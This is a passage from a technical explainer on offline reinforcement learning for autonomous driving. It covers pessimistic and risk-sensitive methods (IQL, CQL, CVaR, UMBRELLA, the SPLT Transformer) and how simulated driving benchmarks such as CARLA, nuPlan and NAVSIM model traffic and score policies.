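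1. Learn a state value $V(s)$ that lies near the top of the Q-values of the recorded actions. Training minimises the average of $|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2$, where $u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise, so a setting $\tau$ above 0.5 gives more weight to the better actions.
2. Learn $Q(s,a)$ from the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, which needs no maximum over actions.
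3. Train the policy to copy the recorded actions, with weights proportional to $e^{\eta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$. A larger $\eta$ favours the better actions more strongly.

In the invented turn from the previous section, going was worth −1 on average and waiting was worth 6, and half the drivers went while half waited. The state value is 3.9 with $\tau = 0.7$, the default in the example code of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and 5.3 with $\tau = 0.9$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the state value approaches 6, the value of the best recorded action.

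The separate state value also keeps luck out of the estimate. Kostrikov and colleagues considered and rejected an earlier formulation that applies the lopsided loss directly to the outcomes of recorded steps. In the invented turn with $\tau = 0.9$, this would give 8.6, more than either action is worth, because the loss would give more weight to the lucky drives. In IQL, the second step averages over what other drivers did, and only the first step gives more weight to high values.

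A third approach, which Selim and colleagues use, lowers an action's value when several critics' estimates of it disagree. *Offline Robot Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Human Expert Sampling* (2022) defines the uncertainty of an action as the variance of the estimates. The policy can then maximise a lower bound,

$$Q_{\text{low}}(s,a) = \mu(s,a) - k\,\sigma(s,a),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean estimate, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across critics and $k$ sets the degree of caution. If five critics value a familiar action at 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, the bound with $k=1$ is about 5.4. If they value a rare one at 2, 5, 9, 12 and 17, the mean is higher, at 9, but the bound is only 3.7. The method works if critics disagree where data are scarce, and it fails if they all make the same error.

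### Planners that exploit errors in their model

Some offline methods learn a model of how traffic develops and search for actions that score well in it. If the log contains no example of a car pulling out one second ahead of another, the model has to extrapolate, and it may predict that the two cars miss each other. A planner that compares many action sequences is likely to find that error, because the error makes a quick turn look free of risk.

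*UMBRELLA* (Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier methods, MOPO and MOReL, that use the model's uncertainty to lower the reward in situations the log doesn't cover. This discourages the planner from relying on the model's predictions in those situations, but neither method represents the different ways a familiar situation can develop.

UMBRELLA, their own planner, addresses the two problems separately. To represent other drivers' behaviour, the model takes a random input $z$, and different values of $z$ produce different futures from the same scene and action. To represent gaps in the data, Diehl and colleagues train several copies of the model from different starting weights. At each planning step, UMBRELLA does the following:

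1. It draws several values of $z$ and keeps each one fixed for a whole imagined drive, on the assumption that drivers don't keep changing their style.
2. It proposes actions with a behaviour-cloned policy plus some noise, and predicts the resulting states with one copy of the model.
3. It adds up the rewards, averaged over all copies, and adds an estimate of the return after the planning horizon.
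4. It averages the action sequences, giving each a weight proportional to $e^{\kappa R}$, where $R$ is its predicted return and $\kappa$ is a setting. The vehicle carries out the first action, and planning starts again.

A pessimistic variant, UMBRELLA-P, uses only the drives from the copy of the model whose predicted returns have the lowest total.

Diehl and colleagues tested the planners in the driving simulator CARLA on a left turn across traffic, with six other vehicles. They also tested MBOP, a planner that differed only in that its model lacked the random input. Each figure is the share of 30 drives that reached the goal in time without a collision.

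| Planner | Starting positions as in training | New starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| MBOP | 27% | 20% |
| UMBRELLA | 63% | 43% |
| UMBRELLA-P | 50% | 53% |

A model that predicts a single future tends to average the possible ones. UMBRELLA's advantage over MBOP is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for pessimism is weaker, because UMBRELLA-P succeeded in 16 drives in the new positions and UMBRELLA in 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

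A planner can represent several futures and still choose a risky plan. The weights in the last step favour imagined drives in which other people cooperated. If UMBRELLA sampled equally many "go" and "wait" plans for the invented turn, with $\kappa = 1$ and outcomes in their true proportions, the "go" plans would receive 81 per cent of the weight. With $\kappa = 0.1$ they would still receive 57 per cent, although waiting is better by 7 points on average. UMBRELLA-P applies the same weights within the copy of the model that it selects, so it protects more against model errors than against unlucky outcomes in traffic.

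### Familiar actions with random results

Suppose an action earns 5 points in 97 per cent of cases and ends in a crash that scores −100 in the other 3 per cent. The alternative always earns 0. The expected return of the risky action is $0.97 \times 5 - 0.03 \times 100 = 1.85$, so a policy that maximises the mean takes the risky action.

If the log contains thousands of examples of both actions, conservatism does little to steer the policy away from the one with an expected value of 1.85. IQL still favours that action. The critics in an ensemble all estimate its value at close to 1.85, so the lower bound is only slightly lower, even though single outcomes differ by 105 points.

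The penalty in CQL depends on how often the policy and the recorded drivers take each action, not on how much the results vary. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), CQL's underestimate shrinks to zero when the policy takes each action as often as the drivers did. Kumar and colleagues also note that the penalty weight $\alpha$ needed for their guarantee falls as the amount of recorded data grows. With enough data, the penalty can almost disappear even though the chance of a crash is still 3 per cent.

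As with the earlier turn that crashes one time in twenty, this isn't overconfidence if the policy estimates the probability correctly. An engineer who objects can raise the crash penalty above about 162, which gives the safe action the higher mean.

But the estimate can be wrong even for a familiar action, because the log may lack its rare bad outcomes. If the log contains 30 examples of the risky action, there is a 40 per cent chance that none ends in a crash. If none does, the critic values the action at 5, and an ensemble trained on the same 30 examples may produce similar values. The error then can't be detected from how often the action appears in the log or how closely the critics' estimates match.

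### Scoring an action by its worst outcomes

A policy can take account of rare crashes by maximising something other than the mean. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction $q$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_q(Z) = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

Here $Z$ is the random return, and $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ is the return at position $u$ when all outcomes are lined up from worst to best. For the risky action, the worst 5 per cent consists of the 3 per cent that crash and another 2 per cent that earn 5 points, so

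$$\text{CVaR}_{0.05} = \frac{3\times(-100) + 2\times 5}{5} = -58.$$

Averaged over the worst 25 per cent of outcomes, the risky action scores −7.6 and loses to the safe action, which scores 0. The risky action overtakes the safe one only when the fraction exceeds 63 per cent. But if the fraction is very small, the measure can't separate different levels of risk. At the worst 1 per cent, every action with at least a 1 per cent chance of crashing scores −100, so a 3 per cent risk and a 30 per cent risk get the same score.

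Computing CVaR requires a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel et al., 2026) uses such critics to estimate both kinds of uncertainty. Disagreement between critics indicates a lack of experience, and the spread of the worst predicted returns indicates randomness.

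Conditional value at risk (CVaR) needs conservatism too when it is used offline. Kostrikov and colleagues note that methods that predict return distributions make the same errors about unrecorded actions. CVaR also can't account for crashes that are missing from the log.

A critic's predicted distribution may be wrong even when it has trained on plenty of experience. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, trained three common methods on simplified Atari games, then restarted the games from saved moments and played each of the two best actions 2,000 times. At the moments where the critics predicted the largest differences in risk between the two actions, the replays contradicted 40 to 95 per cent of the predictions, depending on the method and game. Combining several critics didn't solve the problem.

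The same methods can learn real risks. In a test corridor where the size of each gamble was visible, using CVaR to choose actions led to the safer choice in at least 99 per cent of the cases that Prasad could judge. None of this work involved driving, but it is a reason to compare a driving critic's predicted risks with the outcomes of repeated simulations.

### Two driving systems from 2026

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents RUDC, a system for junctions without traffic lights. RUDC trains online in a simulator, so the results show what CVaR adds when the policy can learn from its own crashes. Five critics predict the distribution of returns, and the policy directly maximises the average of their CVaR estimates for the worst 25 per cent of returns. A safety filter then changes any action that would bring the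 vehicle too close to another car or the road edge, and it becomes stricter when the critics' uncertainty is high.

The hardest test was a left turn in denser traffic than in training. A drive counts as a violation if it ended in a failure such as a collision or a breach of traffic rules, and as frozen if it ran out of time because the car wasn't making progress.

| Version | Success | Violations | Frozen |
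|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble that maximises the mean | 73.2% | 28.5% | 4.5% |
| CVaR without a filter | 83.3% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| CVaR with the adaptive filter | 86.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| Filter with fixed strictness | 8.5% | 3.4% | 88.1% |

CVaR roughly halved the violations without making the vehicle freeze. But the averages come from only three training runs, and the violation rate of the mean-maximising version had a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. The filter also assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed over its short prediction horizon, and it uses a learned correction for the resulting errors.

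DiDrive learns offline from more than 7,000 drives in CARLA. Expert policies produced 80 per cent of the data and random exploration the rest, so the log probably contains more mistakes than one of ordinary human driving. Guo and colleagues first train a diffusion model to imitate the recorded actions, then shift it towards the recorded actions with high estimated values, without evaluating actions outside the log. Other parts of the network strengthen signals such as a short distance to the car ahead and filter out irrelevant background. When driving, the model generates 32 possible actions, 16 critics score each one, and the vehicle takes the action with the highest average score.

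In tests with 60 other vehicles, DiDrive completed 85 of 100 drives without crashing or leaving the road, compared with 74 for CQL and 33 for IQL. Without the step that shifts the model towards high-value actions, it completed 44. In a town missing from the training data, DiDrive completed 81.

Guo and colleagues call DiDrive risk-aware, but it makes its final choice using the mean of the critics, without subtracting anything for disagreement or giving extra weight to bad outcomes. With accurate critics, it would therefore take the 3 per cent gamble. In dense traffic, DiDrive spent 30 per cent of its time less than 2.5 seconds from a potential collision with the vehicle ahead.

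### What too much caution costs

The fixed filter in the RUDC tests had the fewest violations because the vehicle hardly moved. Li and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they made the CVaR fraction very small. The policy then treated normal traffic as dangerous and stopped.

Some safety scores do not reflect this drawback. In the DiDrive tests, a drive counts as a success if the vehicle neither crashes nor leaves the road within 1,000 time steps, however far it travels. In the unfamiliar town with 60 other vehicles, CQL succeeded in 70 per cent of drives but covered 145 metres on average, about half of DiDrive's 283. Its average reward was 1,612, compared with 4,085 for DiDrive.

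Caution can even lead to collisions. Diehl and colleagues also tested their planners on recorded motorway traffic, where the pessimistic UMBRELLA-P avoided a collision in 53 per cent of drives, compared with 60 per cent for UMBRELLA. UMBRELLA-P changed lanes less often, and vehicles behind ran into it more often. Because the test used log replay, those vehicles couldn't brake to avoid it, so the result may reflect the simulation more than the effect of caution on a real road.

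## How simulated driving benchmarks model traffic and score policies

Every simulated driving benchmark needs a rule for moving the other road users, and that rule affects which mistakes end in a collision. For example, the cars that ran into UMBRELLA-P from behind could not brake because the simulator was replaying their recorded movements. The scoring formula determines how much a collision affects the policy's score.

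NoCrash, the CARLA Leaderboard and Bench2Drive run in the virtual towns of the CARLA simulator. NuPlan, InterPlan, Waymax and NAVSIM rebuild short scenes from recordings of real traffic. When other vehicles in these scenes react to the ego vehicle, they usually follow the intelligent driver model (IDM), a rule for keeping a distance from the car ahead.

| Benchmark | Other road users | One run | Main score |
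|---|---|---|---|
| NoCrash | CARLA's built-in driving rules | A route through a small town | Share of routes finished without a collision |
| CARLA Leaderboard | Built-in rules and scripted events | A route of several kilometres | Driving score |
| Bench2Drive | Built-in rules and scripted events | A route of about 150 metres | Driving score and success rate |
| nuPlan | Log replay or IDM | 15 seconds | Closed-loop score |
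| InterPlan | nuPlan scenes with added hazards | One edited scene | Closed-loop score |
| Waymax | Log replay, IDM or the user's own model | 8 seconds | Separate rates, such as collisions |
| NAVSIM, version 1 | Log replay | 4 seconds | PDM score |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | IDM for vehicles, replay for pedestrians | Two stages of 4 seconds | Extended PDM score |

If a policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, log replay and IDM produce the same drive every time, so one run per scene is enough. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) reports identical scores when a test was repeated. CARLA runs vary somewhat, so researchers often drive each route several times and average the results. But in their standard form, none of these benchmarks restarts one scene many times with an oncoming driver who yields only some of the time. The nearly deterministic walking-robot and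 Atari tests that hid optimism bias in 2021 also lacked repeated trials with varying outcomes.

### What log replay distorts

Log replay can be too harsh. Suppose the recorded driver travelled at 10 metres per second with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. A policy that drives the same stretch at 8 metres per second loses 2 metres of that gap every second. After 7.5 seconds the replayed car hits the policy's car, where a real driver would have slowed down. In *CIMRL*, Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024) used log replay to train and test policies at the self-driving company Nuro. They did not expect any policy to reach zero collisions, because a small departure from the recording can cause a crash later in the scene even if the policy drives perfectly.

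Replaying recorded traffic can also be too lenient, since a driver who yielded in the recording always yields again. Over thousands of scenes, some replayed drivers don't yield, and a reckless policy will hit some of them. But those drivers were responding to the recorded driver whose place the policy takes. The oncoming car had usually left room if that driver turned, and had no reason to slow down if that driver waited. A policy can therefore do well by turning where the recorded driver turned, even if it can't cope with an oncoming driver who might or might not yield.

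NuPlan and NAVSIM correct for some of the harshness by ignoring collisions that are not the ego vehicle's fault, including some in which another car hits it from behind. As a result, a policy that merges too close in front of a faster car and is rear-ended may keep its full collision score. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that their test gives little weight to what is behind the vehicle.

### The intelligent driver model

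IDM dates from 2000 and sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to whatever is in front:

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its driver's desired speed, $s$ the gap ahead and $\Delta v$ the speed at which the gap is closing. The desired gap $s^*$ is the sum of a minimum distance $s_0$, the distance the car covers in time $T$, and an allowance for closing speed. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the car's maximum acceleration and its comfortable braking rate. The car speeds up towards $v_0$ on an empty road and brakes when the gap is shorter than $s^*$.

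Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out at 3 metres per second, 20 metres in front of an IDM car travelling at 10. With typical settings ($v_0 = 15$, $a = 1$, $b = 1.5$, $s_0 = 2$ and $T = 1.5$, in metres and seconds), the desired gap is about 46 metres, and the IDM car brakes at 4.4 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible for a real car. If the gap is only 10 metres, the formula gives braking of 20 metres per second squared, more than twice what tyres can manage on a dry road. Unless the simulator caps the braking, the IDM car avoids a crash that no real driver could.

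IDM also leaves out reaction time, distraction by phones and decisions to take priority. In the earlier invented turn, going was worth −1 on average because one driver in ten did not yield. If an IDM car with enough room to stop replaces that driver, it yields every time, and going is worth 10. A policy that ignores the risk then looks better than one that waits.

The rule can also be too harsh, because an IDM car responds only to what is directly in front of it, whereas a human driver may slow down on seeing another car edge towards the junction. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) keeps each IDM car on its recorded path and lets the rule change only its speed, so the car can't swerve either.

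Traffic models learned from data could in principle behave more like people, but they share a problem with offline policies. The further the ego vehicle departs from the recording, the less the situation resembles the training data. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) presents a benchmark that measures how vehicles simulated by such models respond to these departures, and describes earlier tests of this ability as insufficient.

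### Training against traffic that always brakes

Fu and colleagues tested how policies trained in one kind of traffic drive in another. They trained policies in Waymax with a deep Q-network, an online method that learns action values by trial and error. The only reward was a penalty for colliding or leaving the road. One set trained against replayed cars and the other against IDM cars, and each then drove in both kinds of traffic. The figures are averages over three training runs.

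| Training traffic | Test traffic | Drives with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Replay | 8.7% |
| Replay | IDM | 4.9% |
| IDM | Replay | 25.2% |
| IDM | IDM | 6.5% |

The policies trained with IDM collided almost four times as often when the other cars stopped making way for them. Fu and colleagues think these policies had little incentive to avoid collisions because the IDM cars did it for them. A developer who trained and tested only with IDM would have seen a collision rate of 6.5 per cent and had no warning that it could rise in other traffic.

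Some of the collisions under replay must be unfair, because a recorded car drives into a vehicle that wasn't there when the traffic was recorded. These collisions can't explain the gap between 8.7 and 25.2 per cent, since both sets of policies faced the same replayed cars. Speed can't explain it either, because the policies trained on replay covered more of the route than those trained on IDM in both tests and still crashed less. However, all the policies drove much further than the recorded human, so none drove realistically. The experiment also covers only one learning method.

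The training was also online. An offline policy cannot learn that simulated cars always brake, but it can learn something similar from a log in which human drivers nearly always made room.

*SimScale* (2025), by contrast, found that planners trained on simulated scenes scored slightly higher when the traffic in those scenes was reactive. The planners were tested on the harder version of NAVSIM, in which other vehicles follow IDM. One planner scored 44.4 after training with reactive traffic and 43.7 with non-reactive traffic, and another scored 46.7 and 45.6, even though the reactive set had fewer scenes. The differences are small, and the reactive training traffic matched the test traffic. The planners also learned by copying example paths, so they had less opportunity to discover that other cars would get out of the way. Training with reactive traffic seems most dangerous when the policy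 learns by trial and error.

Systems are hard to rank on Waymax because it has no combined score and teams configure it differently. Fu and colleagues' best cloned policy, tested among IDM cars, collided in 4.6 per cent of drives. Booher and colleagues' policy, which chose a new action only twice a second, collided in 16.8 per cent. Because the setups differed, these rates are little evidence of which policy is safer.

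### CARLA's three benchmarks

NoCrash, from 2019, has 25 routes for each of three traffic levels, from empty streets to dense traffic. A route counts as a success if the vehicle reaches the goal in time without a collision. CARLA's built-in driving rules control the other cars, which follow their lanes and stop for obstacles. NoCrash mainly tests basic skills such as turning and keeping a safe distance, and recent work has largely moved to harder benchmarks.

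The CARLA Leaderboard adds scripted situations, such as merging traffic, emergency vehicles and pedestrians who step into the road. A script can force a dangerous encounter, which recorded data rarely contain, but the encounter unfolds in much the same way each time. The main measure is the driving score. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current official rules, the score over $N$ routes is

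$$\text{driving score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i P_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_{ij}},$$

where $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the vehicle completed and $n_{ij}$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ on that route. The coefficient $c_j$ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a fixed object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. Driving too slowly for the surrounding traffic also costs points.

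The previous version multiplied the score by a fixed factor for each infraction. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the factor was 0.60 for each vehicle hit and 0.50 for each pedestrian. Entrants found that they could raise their scores by stopping early. Under the old formula, a policy that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a ten-kilometre route scores $20 \times 0.6^2 = 7.2$ if it stops after two kilometres and 0.6 if it finishes. Under the new formula, it scores 8.3 if it stops and 12.5 if it finishes. CARLA announced the new formula in March 2025 to end this tactic.

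The new formula reduces the penalty for repeated crashes. On a finished route, the first collision with a vehicle takes 41 points off the score, the second takes off another 17, and the third only 9.

Long routes remain very hard. Wizwand's *Autonomous Driving on CARLA Town 13 Leaderboard 2.1 (val)* lists four entries from March 2026 on the validation routes of the current version, 2.1. Their driving scores range from 4.4 to 5.1 out of 100. The four systems completed about 40 per cent of the route distance and had 1.6 to 1.9 collisions per kilometre. These numbers are second-hand because Wizwand aggregates results from other sources.

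Scores on Bench2Drive are far higher, partly because its 220 routes are short and contain only one difficult situation each, so penalties have little distance to build up. One recent planner has a driving score of 83 there even though its success rate is only 60 per cent. If every successful route scored 100, the failed ones averaged about 58, close to the score for finishing a route with one vehicle collision.

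### How a policy that crashes can win

The driving score can rank a dangerous policy above a cautious one. Suppose one policy finishes every route but hits a vehicle on one route in four. A second policy never crashes but gives up before some junctions and completes 88 per cent of the distance. Neither commits any other infraction. Under the current formula, the first policy scores

$$\frac{100+100+100+100/1.7}{4} \approx 89.7,$$

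and the second scores 88.

| Policy | Current formula | Previous formula |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes, hits a vehicle on one route in four | 89.7 | 90.0 |
| Never crashes, completes 88% | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Finishes, hits a pedestrian on one route in four | 87.5 | 87.5 |

Even a policy that runs into a pedestrian on every fourth route finishes only half a point behind the careful one.

The first policy scores higher as long as it hits a vehicle on fewer than 29 per cent of routes. So if waiting lowers the score by 12 points, a policy that maximises the driving score should pull out whenever the chance that the other driver yields is above 71 per cent. In the earlier junction example, which used DiDrive's reward, the threshold was 91 per cent. An overconfident policy can therefore gain points on the Leaderboard by taking risks that a typical training reward would discourage.

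Either policy can come out ahead on the NoCrash measure, which counts only successes. The first policy scores 75 per cent. The second scores 88 per cent if it finishes 88 per cent of the routes and gives up at the start of the rest, but zero if it stops short on every route. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, prefer the driving score because a success rate gives no credit to a vehicle that completes 95 per cent of a route. The Leaderboard also reports each type of infraction per kilometre, and in this example the rate of vehicle collisions would show the difference that the average hides.

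### nuPlan and InterPlan

NuPlan rebuilds recorded scenes and has the policy drive in each for 15 seconds, making ten decisions per second. Its closed-loop score multiplies penalties for serious faults, such as at-fault collisions, by a weighted average of qualities such as progress and comfort. The policy receives the exact positions of other road users and a detailed map instead of camera images, so the score doesn't measure perception.

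Each scene can run with replayed or IDM traffic. Selim and colleagues list these scores for one standard set of scenes:

| Planner | Replay | IDM |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 53.5 | 54.2 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 77.0 |
| PLUTO, without rule-based refinement | 88.9 | 78.1 |
| Flow Planner | 90.4 | 83.3 |
| Selim and colleagues' planner | 91.3 | 84.3 |

The four best planners score 7 to 11 points lower on nuPlan when the traffic reacts, whereas in the Waymax experiment, testing against IDM cars reduced collisions. One difference is that the nuPlan score also covers progress and comfort. Another likely reason is that these planners learned from human traffic. Replay keeps the scene close to their training data, while IDM cars may queue or accelerate in ways that people don't. A drop in the score therefore doesn't prove that a planner had been relying on replayed drivers to yield.

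The results for Selim and colleagues' planner are averages over ten versions of the policy saved late in training. Scores vary by about 1 to 2 points between versions, so the planner's lead of about one point over Flow Planner on these scenes is within that variation. The variation reflects only changes in the policy, since the traffic followed the same rules for every version.

InterPlan edits nuPlan scenes to add rarer problems, such as a jaywalking pedestrian or an obstacle that the vehicle must steer around. The added road users have no recording to replay, so a rule or script has to move them. Planners score much lower on these scenes than on ordinary nuPlan scenes. In October 2026, Selim and colleagues reported overall scores of 62.7 for their planner and 61.8 for Flow Planner. Their planner scored 7.5 points higher in the jaywalking scenes but 21 points lower in those that require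 steering around an obstacle, so a developer comparing only the overall scores would miss both differences.

### NAVSIM's four-second test

NAVSIM is a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing. Open-loop tests compare a policy's planned path with the human driver's, which takes little computation but predicts little about how the policy will drive. In CARLA, Aich and colleagues found that open-loop errors correlated even more weakly with closed-loop results than earlier studies had reported. NAVSIM gives the policy real camera images once, takes its plan for the next four seconds, and simulates the vehicle following that plan while the other road users replay their recorded movements. *BLUE* (2026) notes that because the policy can't revise its plan during the simulation, the test leaves out longer interactions and errors that build up.

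The PDM score, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model, is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC is 0 after an at-fault collision with another road user, 0.5 after one with a fixed object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the vehicle leaves the drivable area. EP compares the vehicle's progress with what the rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 0 if the vehicle comes too close to a collision, and C measures comfort. All five lie between 0 and 1, and the final score is the average over about 12,000 scenes.

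An at-fault collision with another road user reduces the score for the whole scene to zero, which is stricter than CARLA's penalty. A riskier policy can still get a higher average. A policy that collides in one scene in ten but is otherwise perfect scores 90.0, while a policy that never collides but makes 75 per cent of the possible progress scores $(3.75+5+2)/12$, or 89.6. Since each scene lasts four seconds, the first policy crashes once in every 40 seconds of simulated driving.

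The choice of scenes also removes some danger. Dauner and colleagues dropped every scene in which holding speed and direction scored above 0.8, because it was too easy. They also dropped scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8, to ensure that an acceptable solution exists and to filter out labelling errors. A human driver who failed the TTC check could score at most $7/12$, or 0.58, so the second filter also removes these near misses. In the remaining scenes, the human drivers have perfect collision and TTC scores.

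Human drivers average 94.8 on this test, losing points almost entirely on progress. One recent planner has reached 93.5. That is a strong result for four-second plans in scenes that a human drove through safely, but it provides little evidence about how the planner would handle other drivers who behave unexpectedly.

### The second version of NAVSIM

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) replaced the replayed vehicles with IDM vehicles, although pedestrians still follow their recorded paths. It also added a second stage, which uses artificial camera images generated before testing any policy. These images show the scene from several positions where the policy's vehicle might be four seconds later. The policy plans again from each position, and the final score for a scene is the first-stage score times a weighted average of the second-stage scores.

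The weights favour positions close to where the policy's first plan ended. A position at distance $d$ from that point gets a weight proportional to $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ square metres. A position half a metre away counts 29 per cent as much as one exactly at the endpoint, and one a metre away counts less than 1 per cent as much. If the plan ends so far from every prepared position that all the weights round to zero, the software weights the positions equally, as *CodeWAM* (2026) explains.

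The second stage tests whether a policy can recover from its own small errors, which the first version could not test. But the prepared scenes vary the ego vehicle's position, heading and speed, not the other drivers' intentions. The other cars respond to the ego vehicle's new position using the same car-following rule, so no oncoming driver yields in one version of a scene and refuses in another.

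Cao and colleagues compared the new score with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners. The new score accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70 per cent for a single-stage test. This is good evidence that the new test, which takes less compute, can stand in for the longer simulation, but it can't show that either one predicts collisions with human drivers, since nuPlan's reactive traffic also follows IDM.

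The extended score adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and it waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. The waiver makes sense when a driver briefly crosses into the opposite lane to pass a parked lorry. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that numerical instability in a fresh installation of the software sent simulated vehicles off their intended paths in a diagnostic set of 32 scenes. The fault also affected the simulated human driver, so the waiver gave policies credit for rules they had not followed. This can make it harder to distinguish a policy that watches other road users from one that ignores them. Wei and colleagues recommend testing the scoring software with deliberately blind policies before using it to support claims about defensive driving. Their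 audit covered single-stage scoring, so it doesn't show how far the problem affects two-stage results.

Planners from 2026 still have much room to improve on the harder two-stage test. *VITAL* (2026) reports first-stage and second-stage scores of 82.3 and 47.1 for its planner. After further training on the first version of NAVSIM, which replays recorded traffic, the first-stage score rose to 83.3 and the second-stage score fell to 46.2. Both changes are small, but the extra training did not improve the second-stage score, which tests whether the policy can recover from a new position.

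## The braking-car experiment and planning for the worst case

Villaflor and colleagues built a small simulated driving task that restarts the same scene many times while varying another driver's choice, which standard driving benchmarks do not do. Their results were the first direct demonstration of optimism bias in a driving policy.

The ego vehicle follows another car for ten seconds. In half the trials the car ahead brakes hard, and in the other half it speeds away. The ego vehicle cannot tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for the distance it travels and loses 100 points for a crash, so a good policy keeps moving but leaves room to stop.

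Villaflor and colleagues trained each method on about 100,000 recorded time steps and tested it with three random seeds and 100 trials. When they set the Decision Transformer's target to the maximum return, it succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and crashed whenever the car ahead braked.

The drives with the highest returns are those in which the ego vehicle followed closely and the car ahead happened to speed away, so the policy follows closely every time. The policy can choose a new action at every step, unlike in the one-decision examples used earlier to explain optimism bias, but by the time the car ahead brakes, the ego vehicle is too close to stop.

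The crash penalty makes following closely a poor choice. If each metre earns one point, following closely has to gain roughly 100 metres in each trial without a crash to make up for the trials with one. Over ten seconds, that means driving 10 metres per second faster than a cautious policy throughout.

With a lower target return, the Decision Transformer drove safely but slowly, and with a target tuned by hand it did well. The model had therefore learned both safe and dangerous driving from the log, and which one it produced depended on the target an engineer set.

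### How the SPLT Transformer plans

Villaflor and colleagues proposed a planner called the SPLT Transformer ("separated latent trajectory"). It uses one model for the ego vehicle's actions and another for the rest of the world. Each model is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a recorded drive into a short code and learns to reconstruct the drive from it.

The codes are *discrete latent variables*, which work like a few switches, each with a fixed number of positions. Nobody labels the switches, but in the braking-car task, one in the policy model might come to separate close following from hanging back, and one in the world model might separate braking from speeding away.

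Planning then takes five steps:

1. The planner lists every combination of a policy code and a world code.
2. For each combination it imagines a drive. The policy model supplies an action, the world model supplies the next state and reward, and the two keep alternating with their codes unchanged.
3. It scores each imagined drive by its predicted return.
4. For each policy code, it keeps only the lowest score across all the world codes.
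5. It picks the policy code whose lowest score is highest, and the vehicle carries out the first action. Planning then starts again from the new state.

In symbols, the planner chooses the policy code $z_\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{z_\pi}\,\min_{z_w}\,\hat R(z_\pi, z_w),$$

where $z_w$ is the world code and $\hat R$ is the predicted return.

The separation matters because of step 1. A single model of whole drives can offer "follow closely while the car ahead speeds away" as one package, and a search for high returns will take it. With separate codes, close following also has to face the car that brakes. Some invented returns show the effect:

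| Driving style | Car ahead speeds away | Car ahead brakes | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow closely | 150 | −40 | 55 | −40 |
| Hang back | 120 | 55 | 87.5 | 55 |

A search for the single best imagined drive finds the 150 and follows closely. The worst-case rule compares −40 with 55 and hangs back.

Keeping the codes fixed for a whole imagined drive also keeps the search small. If the planner considered two actions and two responses at each of ten steps, it would have to check over a million branches. The SPLT Transformer checks at most 256 combinations of codes, however long the drive is, and only 32 with the settings used for the driving tasks.

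In the five-state example, where action 1 leads to 10 or −10 and action 2 to 6 or 4, the rule compares −10 with 4 and correctly takes action 2. Averaging gives the same answer, since the expected returns are 0 and 5. In the slides presented with the paper, Villaflor and colleagues explain that ordinary reinforcement learning takes the expectation over what the environment might do, robust methods take the minimum, and naive beam search behaves much like a maximum. Neither the five-state example nor the braking car can show that a planner needs the minimum, because averaging also leads to the safe choice in both.

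Two further results in the paper's appendix support this. A version of the planner that took the maximum over the world codes as well as the policy codes succeeded in only 69 per cent of the braking-car trials, so separating the two models is not enough if the search still picks the most favourable future. But implicit Q-learning (IQL), which averages over what other drivers did, succeeded in 100 per cent. The toy task is strong evidence against planning around the best recorded outcome, but it is not evidence that worst-case planning is better than a good estimate of the average.

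"Worst case" here means the worst of the few kinds of behaviour that the world model learned to tell apart. With 32 combinations, and at least one two-way switch used for the policy, the planner can consider at most 16 versions of the traffic. That is plenty for a car that either brakes or speeds away. On a busy street, a rare manoeuvre may not get its own code, and if no car in the log ever braked hard, the planner has no data showing that one could.

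### Mixed results in CARLA

The effect is clear in the toy task but mixed in the two larger experiments, which use the CARLA simulator. One uses a modified version of the NoCrash benchmark, and the other uses routes from the CARLA Leaderboard.

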